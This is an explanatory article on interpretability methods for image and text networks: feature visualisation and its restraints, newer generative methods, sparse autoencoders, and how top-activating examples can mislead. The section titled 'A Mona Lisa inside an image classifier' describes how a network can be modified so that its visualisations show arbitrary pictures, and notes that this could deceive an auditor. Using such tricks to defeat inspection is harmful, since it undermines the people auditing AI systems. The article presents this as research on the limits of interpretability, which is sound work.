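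This study differs from the ones with dogs in two ways. The model's final step receives only the contents of the rectangle, so the rectangle isn't an estimate of what the model used. People can also check the evidence themselves. Anyone who can read can confirm the answer if the rectangle contains the words "Vanderbilt University", whereas a red patch on a dog doesn't tell a layperson its breed. Most of the benefit seems to have come from the rectangle rather than the heatmap. Participants gave the rectangle 6 out of 7 for helping them verify answers, but gave the heatmap only 3.7 for matching where they would have looked themselves.

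The study is small and had no group that saw only the page and the answer, so some participants might have done as well just by reading the document. Indrehus and colleagues take the 15 per cent as a sign that bad explanations don't create false confidence, and participants were less sure of those answers. But they had the whole page in front of them, so a misplaced rectangle may also have kept them from finding the right answer. The design also reduces the model's accuracy. On the larger of two document collections, it answered 61 per cent of questions correctly, against 80 per cent for a similar model that could read the whole page.

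The task also suited heatmaps in the study by Bilgiç and colleagues, where people did better with the improved maps for text prompts. Each photograph contained at least two objects, and participants just had to identify the one the colour was on, which is the only thing a heatmap shows directly.

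## Pictures and examples of what a part of the network responds to

To find out what a network responds to, and not just where, researchers can study what activates one part of it in general, rather than in a single photograph. This part, which researchers often call a unit, may be a neuron, a feature map, a class score or a combination of neurons.

Feature visualisation produces an artificial image that strongly activates a chosen unit of the network. The alternative is to search a collection of real images or passages for the ones that activate the unit most. Neither method explains why the network gave a particular photograph its label.

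### From noise to a picture

Both gradient heatmaps and feature visualisation compute a gradient for every pixel, but feature visualisation uses it to change the image. Software starts with random noise and repeats this step many times:

x ← x + η × ∂f(x) / ∂x

Here x is the image, f(x) is the unit's activation and η is a small step size. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) notes that this climb generally reaches only a local maximum, an image for which no small change raises the activation. A different starting image may therefore lead to a different picture. *SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) shows three stages of such a climb for a feature linked to golf balls: noise, then round shapes, then the dimpled texture of a golf ball.

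Without further measures, gradient ascent usually produces an image full of fine specks that people can't interpret. Many tiny changes can add up to a large effect on a unit. Suppose the gradient at each of an image's 150,000 values is 0.001 or −0.001, in no visible pattern. Changing every value by 0.01 in the direction of its gradient raises the activation by 150,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 1.5, but a viewer would barely notice.

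*Feature Visualization* links these specks to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a network. It also points to layers that move across the image in steps of more than one cell or merge neighbouring cells. These layers leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient during the backward pass, and gradient ascent copies it into the picture. According to the article, nobody fully understands the effect. The problem also occurs in newer models. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) applies feature visualisation to the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 and names its convolutional blocks as a major source of the noise.

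### What each restraint assumes

To get a legible picture, researchers restrain the climb, and each restraint builds in an expectation about what the unit responds to.

| Restraint | How it works | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothness | Penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, or blur the image at every step | The unit doesn't need sharp edges or fine texture |
| Random changes | Shift, turn and resize the image slightly before every step | Small differences in position, angle and size don't matter |
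| Limits on frequencies | Build the image from waves, and slow down or fix the strength of the finest ones | The right picture has about as much fine detail as a photograph |
| A generative model | Search only among images that the model can produce | The unit responds to something the model can draw |

With a smoothness penalty, the software maximises

f(x) − λ × roughness(x)

where the roughness adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and the researcher chooses λ. Imagine that a speckled image has an activation of 10 and a roughness of 40, while an image of a smooth curve has an activation of 8 and a roughness of 5. With λ = 0.02, the speckled image wins by 9.2 to 7.9. With λ = 0.1, the curve wins by 7.5 to 6. The unit responds more strongly to the specks in both cases, but a reader who sees only the second result would call it a curve detector.

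That may still be the more useful picture, because such specks will rarely appear in a photograph. *Feature Visualization* describes the choice as a spectrum, from weak restraints, which give pictures with little connection to real use, to strong ones, which give realistic pictures but may add things that merely tend to occur alongside what the unit detects. Most images in the article were made in 2,560 steps, using a version of the image built from waves, with random shifts of up to 16 pixels and turns of up to 5 degrees.

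A single picture can also show only part of what a unit responds to. An image optimized to activate one unit contained eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. The researchers then generated several images together, with a reward for differences between them. Some had no eyes and one had upward curves, so the unit seemed to respond to fur. Real photographs that activated the unit supported this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars. But the reward for differences can add unrelated details, such as eyes, to the images.

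### Photographs and image generators as guides

Recent methods are designed to make the pictures look more natural. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) searches for an image whose internal activations are distributed like those of real reference images, instead of one that produces the highest activation. For each feature map, the method sorts the activations of both images and compares the largest with the largest, the second largest with the second largest, and so on. If the artificial image has the values 9, 1 and 5 and the reference has 4, 0 and 2, the differences are 5, 3 and 1, and the search then changes the image to shrink them. This discourages pictures that repeat the same eye twenty times, because they have too many high values.

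For a unit inside the network, VITAL uses the image patches that activate the unit most as references. If the unit responds to birds' beaks, many of these patches may also show grass, so VITAL uses layer-wise relevance propagation to give less weight to activations that don't contribute to the unit.

Görgün and colleagues tested whether CLIP, which had no part in making the pictures, could recognise the intended class. Of the pictures made for ResNet-50, CLIP recognised 67 per cent of VITAL's, close to the 69 per cent for real photographs, but only 13 per cent of those from MACO, an earlier method that fixes the strength of each frequency. It recognised 30 per cent of the pictures from a third method, DeepInversion, although ResNet-50 itself classified all of them correctly. In a study with 58 people, participants also rated VITAL's pictures higher, and their descriptions of these pictures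 came closer to the correct class.

These results show that the pictures are recognisable, but not that everything in them matters to the unit. For a class score, VITAL's references are randomly chosen photographs of the class. If nearly all boats in the collection are on water, the method will tend to draw water for "boat", even if water has no effect on the network's "boat" score.

*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) searches for words rather than pixels. A language model fills the gaps in a prompt, and Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images by gradually removing noise, makes an image from it. The classifier's activation for that image then determines how the words should change. In a study with 100 participants, people more often saw a similarity of meaning or context between the regions that heatmaps had marked and DEXTER's images than between those regions and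 images from an earlier method that didn't restrict its prompts to real words. The earlier method did better on shape, texture and colour. This fits an objection in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) that some of what a unit responds to may be lost when it has to be expressed as a text prompt.

Zhou and colleagues let the activation guide the diffusion model directly. Their goal is a whole range of images, in which each natural image becomes more common the more it activates the unit:

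q(x) = p(x) × exp(β × s(x)) / Z

Here p(x) is how common an image is among natural images, s(x) is the activation, β sets the strength of the activation's effect and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. If three kinds of image make up 90, 9 and 1 per cent of a collection and have activations of 0, 1 and 3, the rarest kind's share rises from 1 to 15 per cent with β = 1, and to 72 per cent with β = 2.

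They argue that this is better than collecting all images above some activation threshold. Strong activations are rare, so many of the collected images barely exceed the threshold, and a slightly different threshold can replace many of them. In a simulation with two-dimensional data, their approach stayed closer to the original distribution at the same average activation and changed less when the target level moved. With real images, however, p(x) comes from the diffusion model, so the pictures still depend on what that model has learned about natural images.

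### A Mona Lisa inside an image classifier

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, show that someone with access to a network can make its feature visualisations show almost anything. Their first method relies on how easy it is to tell a photograph from an image on its way from noise to a picture. They trained a small classifier E to output 1 for photographs and 0 for synthetic images, then combined it with a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to doughnuts:

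A = ReLU(D − kE) + ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

Suppose k = 100 and a photograph of feathers gives F = 8 and D = 0. E is 1 for a photograph, so only the second half of the formula is active and A = 8. For a synthetic image, E is 0, so only the first half is active and A = D. The new unit A therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but feature visualisation produces a picture of a doughnut.

The researchers applied this method to every class unit in the Inception-V1 network. They could swap the pictures between units, or make the pictures show the Mona Lisa by building her portrait into a filter. Accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent, because E was occasionally wrong.

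Their second method needs no classifier. They added filters to a ResNet-50 layer that stay inactive unless the activation is higher than any photograph in the training set produces. Feature visualisation easily reaches such activations, so the pictures for all 512 units in the layer were nearly identical. The network's accuracy didn't change. A company could use tricks like these to deceive an auditor, as it could with manipulated heatmaps, but it would need to know which visualisation method the auditor would use.

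Geirhos and colleagues next tested an unmodified network, the original Inception-V1. They reasoned that a good synthetic picture of a cat should activate the same units as photographs of cats do. They compared activations layer by layer, on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. In roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the synthetic pictures scored about 0, which means a synthetic cat was no more similar to a photographed cat than a photographed pizza was. The similarity rose only in the last third.

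Different colours and textures could explain a mismatch in the earliest layers, but the middle layers are supposed to detect parts of objects, so the result is good evidence that these pictures activate class units through an unusual path in the network. The test covered one visualisation method and the class units of one network, so other methods need to be tested separately.

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) presents a method that passes this test. It starts with a photograph instead of noise and exaggerates whatever activates the unit, with a penalty if the activations in a chosen layer move too far from those of the original. The results were more similar to photographs of the class than those photographs were to each other. This is partly due to the penalty, since the pictures drift back towards ordinary feature visualisations without it. The method can also draw parts of a school bus onto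 an iguana where the network had detected nothing like a bus, so the paper uses a heatmap to hide changes in regions that didn't activate the unit in the original photograph.

### What a maximum leaves open

Geirhos and colleagues also prove that the problem goes beyond any particular method. Even a perfect feature visualisation gives only the inputs with the highest and lowest activation, and their values. Take two units with a single input between 0 and 1:

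f(x) = x

g(x) = x¹⁰

Both f and g have their minimum of 0 at x = 0 and their maximum of 1 at x = 1, so their visualisations are identical. At x = 0.8, however, f gives 0.8 and g gives about 0.11, so the visualisations can't show whether the activation there is nearer the top or the bottom of its range.

The theorems extend this to neural networks and to functions that only rise with their inputs. For each unit, there is another with the same extremes for which predicting from the pictures is no better than always guessing the middle of the range. The pictures are fully reliable only for very simple functions, such as a straight line with one input. Like the impossibility theorem for heatmaps, this result describes the worst case. Real units may be easier to predict, but a picture alone can't show that they are.

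### Real photographs as a rival

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested which kind of picture helps people predict a unit's response. Participants saw either synthetic images or photographs as references for a feature map in Inception-V1. They were then asked which of two new photographs activated the feature map more strongly, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

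| Reference images | Participants in the experiment | Synthetic | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine for the highest and nine for the lowest activation | 10 | 82% | 92% |
| The same, in a second experiment | 23 | 72% | 91% |
| One for the highest activation | 23 | about 65% | 73% |

People were also more confident with photographs and answered 3.7 seconds faster on average. Experts did no better than laypeople. Units the method's inventors had singled out as easy to interpret gave only slightly better results than randomly chosen ones, so selective publication doesn't seem to explain the method's good reputation.

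People did much better than chance with the synthetic images, so the images carry information. But the researchers made the task as easy as they could by taking one of the two new photographs from the very top of the activation range and the other from the very bottom. Photographs might also have an unfair advantage over synthetic images when the test images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations are mainly needed for natural inputs, which is a fair answer if the goal is to predict ordinary behaviour.

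People can correctly predict which images activate a unit without knowing what it responds to. If a unit responds to water and the reference photographs all show boats on lakes, participants may look for boats. They will still choose correctly as long as the boats in the test are on water. A photograph of a boat on a trailer would reveal the mistake, because it wouldn't activate the unit. *Feature Visualization* defends synthetic images because optimisation can separate what activates a unit from what usually appears with it.

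### Passages with highlighted words

Researchers rarely use gradient ascent on text, because one word can't be changed gradually into another. They usually list the passages that activate a unit most, and colour each word according to the unit's activation there. Although the result looks like a heatmap, the colours show where the unit was active, not how much each word contributed to an answer. In a transformer, they also don't show which word activated the unit, because each position contains information from other words. For example, a unit that responds to insults could be active on the full stop after one.

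Single neurons are often hard to label because they respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate these. It is a small additional network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of many learned features, only a few of which are active at a time. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) uses this common version:

z = TopK(W_enc × (x − b))

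x̂ = W_dec × z + b

The list x holds the layer's activations for one token. The matrix W_enc turns x into a score for every feature, and TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the others to zero. W_dec then rebuilds the activations from those few features, and b is a learned constant. Training makes the rebuilt list x̂ as close to x as possible. The procedure doesn't name the features, so somebody has to work out what each one means from examples.

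In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues extracted features from a one-layer transformer and published a browser for them. Neuronpedia, a public website, now has pages for features of much larger models. One page, for a feature of Llama 3.1 8B, draws on 24,576 text samples of 128 tokens each and gives GPT-4o mini's label for the feature, "various forms of the Arabic script".

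The vision transformer study borrowed this display for images, marking the most active patch in each image the way a text display marks a word. Most earlier work showed only the whole images that activated a feature most. Seeing the patch helped the researchers make sense of many early-layer features that had seemed meaningless. One responded to L-shaped corners only when they fell neatly within a single patch. Raters who didn't know whether they were looking at a feature or a neuron found features easier to interpret in every layer, and 16 people from outside the field agreed. The ratings don't establish that the descriptions people found were correct.

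*DifFRACT* (2026) shows what features in the image generator FLUX.1 respond to. For some features, it colours a grid of 32 by 32 patches over the generated image, and for others, it colours the words of the prompt. The display covers 256 of the 49,152 features in each set, chosen for how strongly and how often they were active, so they aren't a representative sample.

### A feature that isn't about sled dogs

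Top examples can mislead even when every one of them is genuine. Here is an invented feature that is active on 10,000 tokens in a collection of text:

| Activation | Subject of the passages | Tokens | Share of tokens | Share of total activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | Sled dogs | 40 | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| 4 to 8 | Horses and oxen in harness | 960 | 9.6% | 23.9% |
| Up to 4 | Tow trucks, tugboats and trailers | 9,000 | 90.0% | 74.6% |

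The last column assumes an average activation in the middle of each band. The top 20 passages would all be about sled dogs, although the feature has more to do with pulling a load. Someone who switched the feature off to stop a model from writing about dogs might damage its answers about tow trucks and leave its descriptions of poodles unchanged.

Showing weaker examples as well would help, but an equal number from each band would fill a third of the page with sled dogs, which account for only 0.4 per cent of the invented feature's activations. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post about the features that the AI company Anthropic found in one of its Claude models, proposes printing the share of activations beside each band. A commenter on the post replies that strong activations matter more, since removing weak ones does less harm to a model's predictions, and suggests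 weighting the shares by activation. This would raise the sled dogs' share only to 1.5 per cent.

The examples also depend on the collection they are drawn from. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) finds that neurons in BERT, a widely used transformer for reading text, can appear to encode one simple concept when they encode something far more complex. The same neuron can show different patterns in different collections, and combinations of neurons produce the same illusion. A convincing list of examples is therefore weak evidence that a unit has one simple meaning.

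The paper attributes this to the way BERT arranges sentences internally and to the narrow range of sentences in common text collections. To see how a narrow collection can have this effect, suppose a neuron's activation rises by 2 if a sentence is about sport and by another 2 if it is a question. In a collection of sports news, the top examples would all be questions, because every sentence is already about sport, while in a collection of questions they would all be about sport. Two researchers using these different collections would label the neuron differently, even though each label would fit all the top examples its researcher saw.

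Drawing examples from varied text reduces the risk. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) takes its examples for each neuron from at least two of the many smaller collections that make up The Pile. According to the paper, the illusion could still occur if a neuron reaches its highest activation in only one kind of text.

### Using the pictures to decide what to test

Geirhos and colleagues still recommend feature visualisations for exploring a network, but not for confirming what it does. They advise always using them together with real examples, though they note that other researchers have manipulated those as well. On this view, a feature visualisation can suggest a hypothesis, but confirming it takes other evidence, such as the photographs used for the dog-fur unit.

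An even better test is to change the network and measure the effect. Flovik found a feature whose top images showed churches and petrol pumps with tower-like shapes, and named it "tower". Weakening the feature lowered the network's accuracy on petrol pumps but hardly affected its accuracy on churches, perhaps because the network can also recognise a church by its stained glass. Strengthening the feature raised accuracy on petrol pumps. The top images alone would have suggested that both classes depended on the feature.

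Weakening the feature also slightly raised accuracy on chain saws, and strengthening it lowered that accuracy. Flovik takes this to mean that the network treats towers as evidence against chain saws. But the edit rescales the weights of every neuron the feature involves, and other features use those neurons too, so the effect may have nothing to do with towers. Adding a tower to photographs of chain saws would be a more direct test.
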